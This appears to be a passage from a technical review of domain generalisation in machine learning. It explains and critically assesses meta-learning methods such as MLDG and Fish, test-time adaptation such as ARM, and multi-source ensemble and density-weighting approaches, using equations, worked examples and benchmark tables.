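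When $\alpha$ is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$G(\theta-\alpha\nabla F)\approx G(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta),$$

and the objective becomes

$$F(\theta)+\beta\,G(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta).$$

The first two terms are the ordinary training loss on all source domains. The last term rewards a large dot product between the two gradients. When the dot product is positive, a small gradient step that lowers the loss on one group also lowers it on the other. Ordinary training has no such term, so it can lower its average loss by concentrating on whichever domain is easiest.

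### What the reward can detect

Suppose a model has one weight for shape and one for colour, and the gradient is $(0.5,\,0.8)$ in both groups. The dot product is

$$0.5\times0.5+0.8\times0.8=0.25+0.64=0.89,$$

and colour contributes 72% of it. The reward favours learning from colour because colour helps in both groups. If the relation between colour and label reverses in the meta-test domain, the gradient there becomes $(0.5,\,-0.8)$ and the dot product falls to $0.25-0.64=-0.39$. The reward is now a penalty, and it pushes the model towards parameters where the two groups agree more.

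MLDG can therefore discourage reliance on a spurious feature only if that reliance hurts performance in some source domain. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label in the same direction in both training domains, so relying on it helps whichever domain is held out.

Exposure doesn't guarantee an improvement over pooling either. Suppose the only parameter is a weight $w$ on colour, and the losses in the two groups are $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$ and $\tfrac12(w-b)^2$, so the best weights are $a$ and $b$. With $\beta=1$, the derivative of the expanded objective is

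$$(w-a)+(w-b)-\alpha(2w-a-b)=(1-\alpha)(2w-a-b).$$

This is zero at $w=(a+b)/2$, which is also where pooled training ends. The reward can move the end point only if the loss curves more steeply in one domain than in another, or isn't quadratic. Both are normal in neural networks, where the effect of the reward is hard to predict.

### MLDG's own experiments

Li and colleagues first made nine synthetic domains, each with a slightly different curved boundary between two classes. All the curves followed the same diagonal line. When a small network trained on the pooled data from eight domains, its boundary bent in one corner to fit them. With MLDG, the boundary was nearly straight. The paper shows the boundaries in a figure and gives no error rates.

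On PACS, they used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and got these accuracies on held-out styles:

| Training | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 64.9% | 64.3% | 86.7% | 53.1% | 67.2% |
| MLDG with no virtual step ($\alpha=0$) | 64.4% | 65.4% | 86.7% | 55.3% | 67.9% |
| MLDG on the last layers only | 65.5% | 66.4% | 88.3% | 55.3% | 68.9% |
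| MLDG | 66.2% | 66.9% | 88.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| Variant that rewards only the angle between gradients | 64.7% | 65.3% | 86.8% | 56.9% | 68.4% |

About 2.1 points of MLDG's 2.8-point gain came from the virtual step, and more than half of the total gain came from sketches. The paper doesn't report how much results on PACS varied between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

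The last row directly tests the gradient-agreement explanation. A dot product grows when the gradients get longer as well as when they point the same way, and this variant removes the effect of length. It kept less than half of the gain. But $\alpha$ was 0.0005 and $\beta$ was 1 in the main experiment. If the variant used the same values, its reward could never exceed 0.0005, which is too small to influence training much.

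They also tried MLDG on two simple control tasks. In Cart-Pole, a policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns one point per time step, up to 200. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get over a hill. The domains differed in pole length, cart mass or hill height. Each policy trained on six settings and faced three others, in ten repetitions with different random splits:

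| Training | Cart-Pole, length varies | Cart-Pole, length and mass vary | Mountain Car, steps to the top | Mountain Car, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source domain | 134 | 98 | 191 | 55% |
| Six domains pooled | 97 | 144 | 141 | 5% |
| MLDG | 165 | 171 | 126 | 5% |
| Variant that rewards only the angle | 130 | 148 | 312 | 0% |
| Variant that shrinks the meta-test gradient | 175 | 165 | None | 100% |

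The pooled policy is domain randomisation with six settings, and MLDG beat it on every task. In the first Cart-Pole test, however, the pooled policy's score had a standard deviation of 73, so its low average comes from some very bad runs. Three of the nine settings were chosen at random for testing, so most of the new pole lengths lay between lengths used in training. The variants' results were inconsistent across tasks, and the one that did best on pole length never reached the top of the hill in Mountain Car.

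### Penalties, swapped partners and Fish

Later methods keep the rehearsal but change what it trains. MetaReg, also from 2018, uses it to learn a regulariser, a penalty on the model's parameters. In the example above, the regulariser could penalise a large weight on colour more than a large weight on shape. Episodic training, from 2019, splits the network into a feature extractor and a classifier. It trains each with a partner that has learned from a different domain, so that neither can rely on patterns specific to one domain. This avoids differentiating through a virtual step.

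Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) introduced Fish in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*. The method encourages gradients to agree between every pair of domains. It copies the model, updates the copy with an ordinary gradient step on each source domain in random order, then moves the original model part of the way towards the copy.

These plain steps reward agreement because each one starts where the previous one ended. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two domains at the starting point, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ their matrices of second derivatives. After a step of size $\alpha$ on domain 1, the gradient on domain 2 is about $g_2-\alpha H_2g_1$. Averaged over both orders, the sum of the two gradients is

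$$g_1+g_2-\frac{\alpha}{2}\big(H_2g_1+H_1g_2\big)=g_1+g_2-\frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2).$$

The model's parameters move in the opposite direction to this sum, which lowers both losses and raises the dot product. Fish does not compute second derivatives, and Shi and colleagues found it about ten times faster than optimising the dot product directly.

The Fish paper gives an example in which pooling fails. Half the examples have label 0 and no active features. Another 40% have label 1, with both a shared feature and a feature unique to their domain active. In the last 10%, only the shared feature is active, and 30% of these have label 1. Predicting from a training domain's own feature is right 97% of the time in training but only 57% in a new domain, where that feature never appears. Predicting from the shared feature is right 93% of the time in every domain. In the new domain, ERM scored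 57% and Fish scored 93%.

A second test used images of coloured squares and ovals. Each source domain had its own pair of colours, one for each shape, and the test images mixed the colours up. With ten domains, Fish was over 90% accurate, while ERM did no better than chance. But ERM reached 95% with 40 domains, so collecting more domains solved the problem without meta-learning.

To check that domains matter, Shi and colleagues also ran Fish with randomly grouped examples:

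| Training | Coloured shapes, 10 domains | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.0% | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% |
| Fish, random groups | 50.0% | 83.9% | 77.7% | 66.5% |
| Fish, grouped by domain | 100.0% | 85.5% | 77.6% | 68.6% |

Grouping by domain was decisive when the domains exposed the misleading colours. It added two points on Office-Home but gave no gain over ERM on PACS or VLCS. Results on WILDS were also mixed. Fish raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.3% to 74.7%, but its macro F1 on iWildCam was 22.0, compared with 31.0 for the benchmark's ERM and 25.1 for ERM in the team's own run. The team acknowledges that Fish has trouble beating ERM when there are very many domains.

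It is also unclear whether Fish reliably aligns gradients. Shi and colleagues measured rising agreement between the domains' gradients on the coloured shapes. But *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) found that on Colored MNIST and PACS, the angles between them fluctuated considerably and the gradients agreed less than under ERM. It also found no significant improvement in accuracy.

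### Too few domains to practise on

Most image benchmarks have only three source domains, so a method that holds out one at a time can simulate just three different shifts. In their survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024) list the lack of variety in simulated shifts as one of the main challenges. They add that even a well-trained model can fail on a target domain far from all the sources.

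Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization*, tried to get more practice from the same data. Their method goes through the source domains one after another and counts the loss on each domain after learning from the earlier ones. Three domains can come in six orders, and $N$ domains in $N!$. They also reran older methods on PACS, VLCS and IXMAS, a dataset of human actions filmed from five camera angles:

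| Method | IXMAS | VLCS | PACS | Training time on PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 92.2% | 71.2% | 79.1% | 11 minutes |
| MetaReg | 91.8% | 70.4% | 80.4% | 20 minutes |
| MLDG | 91.9% | 72.3% | 80.7% | 50 minutes |
| Sequential MLDG | 92.8% | 73.5% | 81.5% | 73 minutes |
| Sequential MLDG, fast version | 92.7% | 72.8% | 81.4% | 11 minutes |

MetaReg did worse than pooling on two of the three datasets, and MLDG did worse on one. The sequential method beat both on all three, but extra practice may not be the reason. In a first-order approximation, all six orderings of three domains reward the same three dot products, one for each pair of domains. Plain MLDG covers the same pairs as it rotates the meta-test domain, so the six orderings add little to its three rehearsals.

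MLDG is slow because it differentiates through the virtual step. The derivative of the meta-test term is

$$\big(I-\alpha H_F\big)\,\nabla G(\theta'),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_F$ holds the second derivatives of the meta-train loss. A computer can evaluate this product without storing the whole matrix, but it has to backpropagate twice. A common shortcut treats the direction of the virtual step as a constant, which removes $H_F$. The fast sequential version goes further and takes ordinary steps, like Fish, which made it about as quick as pooling.

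Splitting the data by class as well as by domain is another way to get more out of few domains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios*, for targets that may contain classes absent from training. For example, the meta-train group might hold photos of dogs and sketches of guitars, and the meta-test group photos of guitars and sketches of dogs. They designed the split to balance the boundaries between classes, and report better recognition of unknown classes without losing much accuracy on known ones.

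The split also makes style predict the class perfectly in the meta-train group and wrongly every time in the meta-test group. This is the kind of reversal that gave a dot product of $-0.39$ above, and the split creates it even if no source domain contains one. It can do so only for features that differ between the source domains, so it would not expose a cue that all of them share.

### When the two gradients conflict

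A negative dot product is evidence of a misleading feature, but it can also make training unstable. Researchers have examined this in detectors of fake speech, which have to cope with new speech generators that appear faster than anyone can retrain them. Qin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DGS-MLDG*, trained a detector on 22 kinds of fake speech, each treated as a domain. MLDG's meta-train gradient $f$ and meta-test gradient $g$ often pointed in opposing directions. When they do, the proposed "gradient surgery" removes the part of $g$ that opposes $f$:

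$$g_{\text{new}}=g-\frac{g\cdot f}{\|f\|^2}\,f\qquad\text{if } g\cdot f<0.$$

This can discard useful evidence. In the example with shape and colour, adding the meta-train gradient $(0.5,\,0.8)$ and the meta-test gradient $(0.5,\,-0.8)$ gives $(1,\,0)$, which changes only the weight on shape. Surgery turns the meta-test gradient into $(0.72,\,-0.45)$. The sum becomes $(1.22,\,0.35)$, so the weight on colour moves in the direction that only the meta-train group supports. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes an older method, AND-mask, which instead sets a component of a domain's gradient to zero if most other domains disagree with its sign.

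The experiments on speech were more favourable to surgery than this example. The measure is the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it rejects real speech:

| Test set | ERM | MLDG | MLDG with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2021 | 0.92% | 1.05% | 1.00% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 8.57% | 9.69% | 10.24% |
| CFAD, unseen part | 24.33% | 24.16% | 23.86% |
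| ADD 2023, first round | 19.16% | 18.14% | 17.76% |
| ADD 2023, second round | 23.23% | 23.03% | 23.19% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.71% | 6.47% | 5.23% |
| CodecFake | 7.66% | 7.24% | 6.76% |

Qin and colleagues count the last five as tests on other datasets. On these, MLDG reduced the mean error by 2.5% relative to ERM, and surgery reduced it by 5.3%. Both methods did worse than ERM on the two ASVspoof tests, which are close to the training data. Protecting the meta-test gradient instead of the meta-train gradient gave higher errors on all five other datasets.

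Even without a conflict, agreement does not determine the direction of the update. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the argument for Fish holds for any weighted sum of its successive steps. Fish moves towards the copy's final position, which favours the domain that came last. The paper's arithmetic meta-learning moves towards the average of the copy's positions after each domain. With three domains, this gives the steps weights of $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac16$. If each position is close to the best one for its domain, their average is near the centre of the three best positions, even though the steps have unequal weights.

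This raised the average accuracy on five image datasets to 65.0%, compared with 63.9% for Fish, 63.6% for MLDG and 63.3% for ERM. Part of the gain may come from correcting the optimiser. Implementations of Fish often use Adam, whose momentum keeps 90% of the previous direction at each step, so the gradients of different domains mix. On PACS, Fish scored 85.4% with momentum in its inner steps and 86.1% without. Some earlier disappointing results may therefore have been poor tests of the idea. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a good balance between source domains need not be good for an unseen one.

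### Agreement and flatness

Flatness is another sign of good generalisation, besides gradient agreement. A minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and many methods search for flat minima. Ballas and Diou (2026) argue in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* that neither property can replace the other.

Their theorem concerns new domains that come from the same distribution as the $K$ source domains. Let $H$ be the average matrix of second derivatives at the best parameters and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the gradients across domains. If training ends at the minimum of the source loss plus random noise of size $\sigma$, the expected excess risk is approximately

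$$\frac{1}{2K}\operatorname{tr}\big(H^{-1}\Sigma\big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term measures disagreement between domains and the second measures sharpness. Because $H$ appears inverted in only one of them, a flatter loss makes the same disagreement more costly.

A one-parameter version of their counterexample shows why. Give each domain the loss $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2+b\theta$, with $b=1$ in half the domains and $b=-1$ in the rest. The curvature is $\lambda$, and the disagreement $\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)$ is $1/\lambda$:

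| $\lambda$ | Curvature | Disagreement | Best $\theta$ in the two kinds of domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | $-100$ and $100$ |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | $-0.01$ and $0.01$ |

In the flat case, the domains need very different parameters, and a few source domains give a poor estimate of the best compromise. In the sharp case, the domains need nearly the same parameters, but a small error in $\theta$ increases the loss substantially. A method that accounts for only one of the two quantities can miss a problem in the other.

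The theorem assumes smooth losses and a single well-defined minimum, and Ballas and Diou acknowledge that it guarantees nothing for deep networks. Their algorithm searches for flat regions and adds noise to the updates when the domains' gradients conflict. With a CLIP model, it averaged 78.9% accuracy on the five image datasets, compared with 75.5% for ERM. Removing the noise lowered accuracy on Office-Home only from 87.1% to 86.8%, so the noise, which is meant to promote agreement between the gradients, contributed little there.

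Work on fake speech also suggests that flatness helps. Qin, Lee and Tu (2026), in *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization*, compared MLDG with pooled training on the same augmented data, using two detectors and four test sets. MLDG won only three of the eight comparisons. They then changed the virtual step to

$$\theta'=\theta-\Big(\alpha-\frac{\rho}{\|f\|}\Big)f,$$

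which shifts its end point towards a higher meta-train loss by a distance $\rho$. This version beat both MLDG and pooling in all eight comparisons, though with only one random seed.

With their settings, $\alpha=0.001$ and $\rho=0.01$, the bracket is negative whenever the gradient's norm is below 10. The virtual step then makes the model worse on the meta-train domains, the opposite of what MLDG's virtual step does. If that happened often, the improvement probably came from finding flatter regions rather than from rewarding agreement.

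### Learning to adapt without labels

All the models so far stay fixed once training ends. Another branch of meta-learning trains models to adapt to a new domain using unlabelled examples from it. It began with the flow-cytometry predictor of Blanchard, Lee and Scott, which received a new patient's whole sample along with the cell to classify. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) develops the method from the hypothesis that a domain's input distribution carries information about how to label its inputs. It proves that the error approaches the best possible as the number of domains and the number of examples in each grow, including the unlabelled examples from the target domain.

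*Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) extended this to neural networks. Its example is a handwritten character that could be a 2 or an "a", depending on the writer. A fixed model that sees only this character must misclassify it for some writers. Unlabelled samples of the writer's other characters can resolve the ambiguity.

Their method, ARM, trains a predictor $f_\theta$ together with an adaptation rule $h$, which has its own parameters $\phi$. At each step it draws $K$ examples from one source domain $i$, adapts the predictor to their inputs, and measures the loss afterwards:

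$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(f_{\theta'}(x_k),y_k\big)\Big],\qquad \theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi).$$

Training the rule requires labels, but the rule takes only inputs, so it works the same way at test time. One version computes a learned summary of each input and gives the predictor the average as context. Another takes a gradient step on a learned loss computed without labels. The simplest, ARM-BN, uses batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and spread. ARM-BN computes these statistics from one domain's examples at a time, in both training and testing.

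Zhang and colleagues tested on 35 new writers and on images with 22 new kinds of corruption, such as blur or noise:

| Method | Writers, average | Writers, worst | Corruptions, average | Corruptions, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 49.6% |
| Statistics from the test batch, no meta-training | 81.1% | 66.9% | 79.4% | 62.5% |
| ARM-BN | 85.7% | 72.6% | 80.9% | 71.1% |

Meta-training produced most of the average gain for new writers. For corrupted images, recomputing the statistics produced nearly all of the average gain, though meta-training added more than eight points on the worst corruption. The models had trained with batches of 50 examples but needed fewer at test time. In two experiments with examples arriving one at a time, accuracy came close to its full level within 10 examples in one and 25 in the other.

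Adaptation did not help on the standard image benchmarks. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, ARM averaged 61.7% on the five datasets, below ERM's 63.3%. A likely reason, given in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, is that context helps only if a single input doesn't already reveal its domain. A single sketch is recognisable as a sketch, whereas a single character reveals little about a person's handwriting.

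In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) connect this approach with in-context learning, the ability of large language models to pick up a task from their prompt. Their method uses the unlabelled examples seen so far from a domain as context for the next prediction. They report significant improvements on new domains, and prove that the context can bring the predictor closer to the best one for that domain.

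These methods come closer to domain adaptation because their predictions depend on data from the target domain. Marginal transfer learning uses a sample of that data, ARM uses a batch or a stream, and the method of Gupta and colleagues uses earlier inputs. None of them needs target data during training, so different hospitals could use the same model without retraining it. But the first patient at a hospital would get little benefit, and a batch that mixed patients from several hospitals could give misleading context. If the inputs carry no information about how the labels change between domains, no amount of unlabelled data helps.

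## Combining submodels trained on separate domains

Meta-learning favours updates that help in several domains at once, so it tends to keep the features that domains share. An ensemble of per-domain submodels also keeps features specific to each domain. If a new hospital's slides resemble those of two source hospitals, the submodels for those two may classify the new slides more accurately than a single model that has to work for every hospital.

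Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning* that a model restricted to features shared by all source domains loses more useful information as the sources become more varied. In their example, aeroplane pictures from five source domains have little in common except the aeroplane's shape. Such a model would have to ignore texture, although texture can help to recognise aeroplanes in an unseen style.

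Researchers may also have to combine submodels because they cannot pool the training data. Privacy rules may let hospitals share a trained model but not their patients' records, and a speech laboratory may have kept a model but not the hundreds of gigabytes of recordings it was trained on.

### Why a fixed blend can fail

The theory dates from 2008, when Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, studied how to combine models without the labelled data. They assume $K$ source domains, each with a submodel $h_i$ whose expected loss on its own domain is at most $\varepsilon$. They also assume that the distribution $D_i$ of each domain's inputs is known, and that the target is a mixture of the sources:

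$$D_T(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i D_i(x),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

The obvious way to combine submodels, averaging their outputs with fixed weights, can fail even when each submodel is perfect on its own domain. Suppose the only possible inputs are $a$ and $b$, and the correct output is 1 at $a$ and 0 at $b$. The first source contains only $a$, and its submodel always outputs 1. The second contains only $b$, and its submodel always outputs 0. Any fixed weighted average of the two gives the same output at $a$ and $b$, so it cannot be correct at both.

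Now let the target be half $a$ and half $b$. A blend that gives weight $z$ to the first submodel outputs $z$ everywhere, so its error is $1-z$ at $a$ and $z$ at $b$. The average is

$$\tfrac12(1-z)+\tfrac12 z=\tfrac12,$$

whatever the value of $z$. No fixed blend does better than either submodel alone.

### Weighting each submodel by its domain's density

The remedy is to let the weights depend on the input. Mansour and colleagues weight each submodel by how likely its domain is to produce that input:

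$$h_\lambda(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\lambda_i D_i(x)}{\sum_j\lambda_j D_j(x)}\,h_i(x).$$

At $a$ the second domain has density zero, so the first submodel gets all the weight, and at $b$ the reverse happens. The error falls from one half to zero.

The general guarantee has a short proof. For a convex loss $\ell$, the loss of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the losses. Multiplying by $D_T(x)$ cancels the denominator, so if $f(x)$ is the correct output,

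$$\sum_x D_T(x)\,\ell\big(h_\lambda(x),f(x)\big)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\sum_x D_i(x)\,\ell\big(h_i(x),f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

The combined model is therefore at least as good on the mixture as the worst submodel is on its own domain.

This version of the rule needs the target's mixing weights $\lambda$, which are unknown in domain generalisation. Using equal weights instead can raise the loss to as much as $K\varepsilon$, and in one case with two sources it reaches $2\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$.

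Mansour and colleagues prove that one set of weights $z$ works for every mixture of the sources. A fixed-point theorem guarantees weights for which the combined model $h_z$ has almost the same loss $\gamma$ on every source, so its loss on any mixture is also about $\gamma$. The inequality above limits the loss to $\varepsilon$ on the mixture with weights $z$. So $\gamma$ is at most about $\varepsilon$, and so is the loss on every other mixture.

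The proof shows that such weights exist but gives no way to find them. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, supplied an algorithm and tested it on three collections of digits: photographed house numbers (SVHN) and two sets of handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS). It needed 200 labelled images from each domain to set the weights. The accuracies were:

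| Model | SVHN | MNIST | USPS | Average over these and their mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN submodel | 92.3% | 66.9% | 65.6% | 78.8% |
| MNIST submodel | 15.7% | 99.2% | 79.7% | 55.8% |
| USPS submodel | 16.7% | 62.3% | 96.6% | 46.9% |
| Equal blend | 75.7% | 91.3% | 92.2% | 84.0% |
| Density-weighted | 91.4% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| One network on pooled data | 90.9% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 94.6% |

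A submodel can be almost useless outside its own domain, as the MNIST submodel was on house numbers. In that experiment, density weighting prevented most of the damage that such submodels did to the equal blend, but it was no better than pooling. On Office, a set of photographs of office objects from three sources, the density-weighted model averaged 84.7%, compared with 81.6% for the equal blend and 83.6% for pooled training. Density weighting is therefore most useful when the data can't be pooled. Every test set in both experiments was one of the sources or a mixture of them, so none was an unseen domain.

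### Targets that are not mixtures

A real target is rarely an exact mixture of the sources. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, extend the guarantee to any target distribution $P$. In the simplest version of their bound, $Q$ is the mixture of sources nearest to $P$, and $\rho$ is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$. The loss on the target is then at most

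$$\rho\,(\varepsilon+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes.

One of their experiments shows how a target can be close to a mixture of the sources without being one. Four clusters of points lie at the corners of a square. The first source contains clusters 1, 2 and 3, the second contains 1, 3 and 4, and the target contains all four equally. Clusters 1 and 3 make up two thirds of any mixture of these sources but only half of the target. An equal mixture gives clusters 2 and 4 one sixth each, whereas the target gives them a quarter each, so $\rho$ is at most 1.5. Each submodel fails in the corner that its source left out. The density-weighted rule avoids both failures because, in each of those corners, it relies on the submodel whose source included that cluster.

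The bound can't be much tighter. If a combined model is wrong on 2% of the inputs in $Q$, a target that contains those inputs five times as often will have an error of 10%. If the target contains inputs that no source can produce, $\rho$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. This is the usual situation in domain generalisation, as when the sources are photos, paintings and cartoons and the target is sketches. The rule may still work there, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

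The weights themselves can be misleading on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the inputs of two domains follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 1. The ratio of the second density to the first is

$$\frac{D_2(x)}{D_1(x)}=e^{\,x-1/2}.$$

At $x=10$ this is about 13,000, so with $\lambda_1=\lambda_2$ the rule relies almost entirely on the second submodel. But that input is nine standard deviations from the second domain's mean, and the submodel was probably trained on nothing like it. The ratio measures how much more likely an input is under one domain than the other, so it can be large even when the input is very unlikely under both.

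The original theory also assumes that the same input has the same correct output in every domain. The 2009 paper allows source labels to differ from the target's, but its bound then has an extra term, which is at most $K$ times the largest average difference between source and target labels on target inputs.

In the same paper's one test on new domains, Mansour and colleagues trained submodels to predict ratings from the text of product reviews in two categories, then tested the combination on an equal mixture of two other categories. The combination did significantly better than either submodel alone. They did not compare it with a fixed blend in this test, so the gain may not have come from density weighting.

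### Replacing densities with a domain classifier

Estimating the density of an image is much harder than guessing which source it came from. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, show that the easier task is enough. If a classifier sees equally many examples from each source and learns the correct probability $q(i\mid x)$ that $x$ came from source $i$, Bayes' rule gives

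$$q(i\mid x)=\frac{D_i(x)}{\sum_j D_j(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\lambda_i\,q(i\mid x)}{\sum_j\lambda_j\,q(j\mid x)}=\frac{\lambda_i D_i(x)}{\sum_j\lambda_j D_j(x)}.$$

The classifier's probabilities can replace the densities without changing the rule.

On the digits, this raised the average accuracy from 94.7% to 95.4%. On a mixture of all four product review categories, weighting by the estimated densities did no better than an equal blend, as both had a mean squared error of 1.65. The domain classifier reduced the error to 1.59, which shows that the improvement depends on good weights. The guarantee still requires a target close to a mixture of the sources.

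### A network with one classifier per source

Mancini, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2018), in *Best Sources Forward*, combined the submodels and the domain classifier in a single network. It processes an image $x$ as follows:

1. Shared layers turn the image into features.
2. For each source $j$, a separate classifier $f_j$ computes a score for every class.
3. A domain branch estimates the probability $w_j$ that the image came from source $j$.
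4. The network combines the scores into its final output.

The last step uses the formula

$$F(x)=(1-\alpha)\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_j f_j(x)+\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}f_j(x).$$

The first sum resembles the rule of Cortes and colleagues with equal $\lambda_i$. The second, a domain-agnostic term, gives every classifier the same weight. Mancini and colleagues added it because a source with few images may produce a weak classifier. During training the network uses equal weights with probability $\alpha$ (0.25 in the main experiments), so that each classifier also learns from the other sources. Training minimises both the classification loss and a domain-prediction loss, which teaches the branch to recognise the sources.

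On Rotated MNIST, the network had these accuracies on the hidden angle:

| Method | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 84.6% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 82.9% | 94.8% | 82.1% | 89.1% |
| Mancini's network | 85.6% | 95.0% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 95.9% | 84.3% | 92.0% |

The domain branch mostly selected the source angles nearest to the hidden one, as intended. Mancini and colleagues attribute the large gain at 45 degrees to this, because a middle angle has sources on both sides. But so do 30 and 60 degrees, and the earlier method's scores did not dip there. Those scores came from another paper, so the dip at 45 degrees may reflect a difference in data or training. Without that angle, the average lead shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.9. The comparison also leaves out a network trained on the pooled angles.

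Errors are about three times as frequent at 0 and 75 degrees as at the angles in between, roughly the same ratio as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for plain ERM. For an upright digit, the domain branch can favour the 15-degree classifier, but it can't extrapolate beyond it. Suppose each submodel had learned to correct for its own angle, and the ensemble averaged those corrections. With sources from 15 to 75 degrees and non-negative weights, the average correction would be at least 15 degrees, although an upright digit needs none.

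### What the domain-agnostic term adds

On PACS, Mancini's network averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.1% for plain AlexNet and 70.0% for MLDG. The figure for plain AlexNet came from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the 3.2-point gain.

Varying $\alpha$ gives a more controlled comparison. Mancini and colleagues did this without fine-tuning the pretrained network. The averages in the last column follow from their four scores:

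| $\alpha$ | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2% | 54.5% | 90.7% | 52.4% | 65.7% |
| 0.25 | 64.1% | 60.6% | 90.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 61.0% | 90.4% | 49.1% | 66.1% |
| 0.75 | 64.0% | 60.9% | 90.5% | 47.8% | 65.8% |
| 1 | 63.0% | 60.1% | 90.5% | 47.5% | 65.3% |

In the paper's results, specialised classifiers alone ($\alpha=0$) have a lower average accuracy than the mixed versions, although the paper states that they do best on average. They do best on three of the four styles, but their lower accuracy on cartoons (54.5%, compared with 60.6% at $\alpha=0.25$) brings down their average.

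At $\alpha=1$ every classifier learns from every image with the same weight, so together they behave much like one pooled classifier. The best mixed version beats this setting by only 0.8 points, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs, so the averages are too close to establish the best $\alpha$. The effects on individual styles are larger and go in opposite directions for cartoons and sketches.

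### Training the submodels to work together

The domain branch in Mancini's network, which learns the weights, may not be necessary. *Domain Generalization with Domain-Specific Aggregation Modules* (D'Innocente and Caputo, 2018) attaches a separate branch for each source to a shared network. Each branch combines features from several of the network's layers and trains only on its own source. At test time, the method sums the branches' outputs with equal weights. With AlexNet, it averaged 71.2% accuracy on PACS, slightly above Mancini's network.

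With ResNet-18, a newer network, it averaged 80.7%, against 79.6% for pooled training. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 77.8% on sketches but fell from 75.9% to 72.4% on cartoons. On Office-Home, the average rose from 59.8% to 60.8%.

D'Innocente and Caputo also trained a linear classifier on features from different parts of the ResNet-18 network. On PACS it scored 81.5% with the shared features, 81.6% with those from the branches, and 81.5% with both. The branches seem to have contained little useful information that the shared layers lacked. But the shared features beat those of an ordinary network trained on the pooled domains, which scored 80.6%, so the branches may have helped mainly by changing what the shared layers learned.

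Domain adaptive ensemble learning (DAEL), the method of Zhou and colleagues, trains the submodels to be accurate as a group. It has shared layers and a classifier $E_i$ for each source, which they call an expert. Each source takes a turn as a stand-in for the unseen target. The expert for that source predicts the label of a lightly edited image, $a(x)$, and the other experts' average prediction on a heavily edited version, $A(x)$, has to match it:

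$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\Big\|E_i(a(x))-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}E_j(A(x))\Big\|^2.$$

Training adds this term to each expert's ordinary loss on its own source domain. Like meta-learning, the method simulates the shift to a new domain, but without a virtual step. At test time, it averages all the experts equally.

The formula applies to the average of the experts' predictions, so individual experts can differ. Suppose the target probability is 0.7 and the other two experts predict 0.9 and 0.5. Their average matches the target, so this term changes neither of them. If each expert had to match the target separately, training would push both towards 0.7 and remove the difference between them.

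DAEL scored 83.4% on PACS, compared with 79.5% for a single classifier trained on pooled data. Accuracy on cartoons, however, fell from 75.9% to 74.4%. On Office-Home, DAEL scored 66.1% and the single classifier 64.7%. All of that gain came from clip art, where accuracy rose from 49.4% to 55.1%. Accuracy on the other three styles changed by half a point or less.

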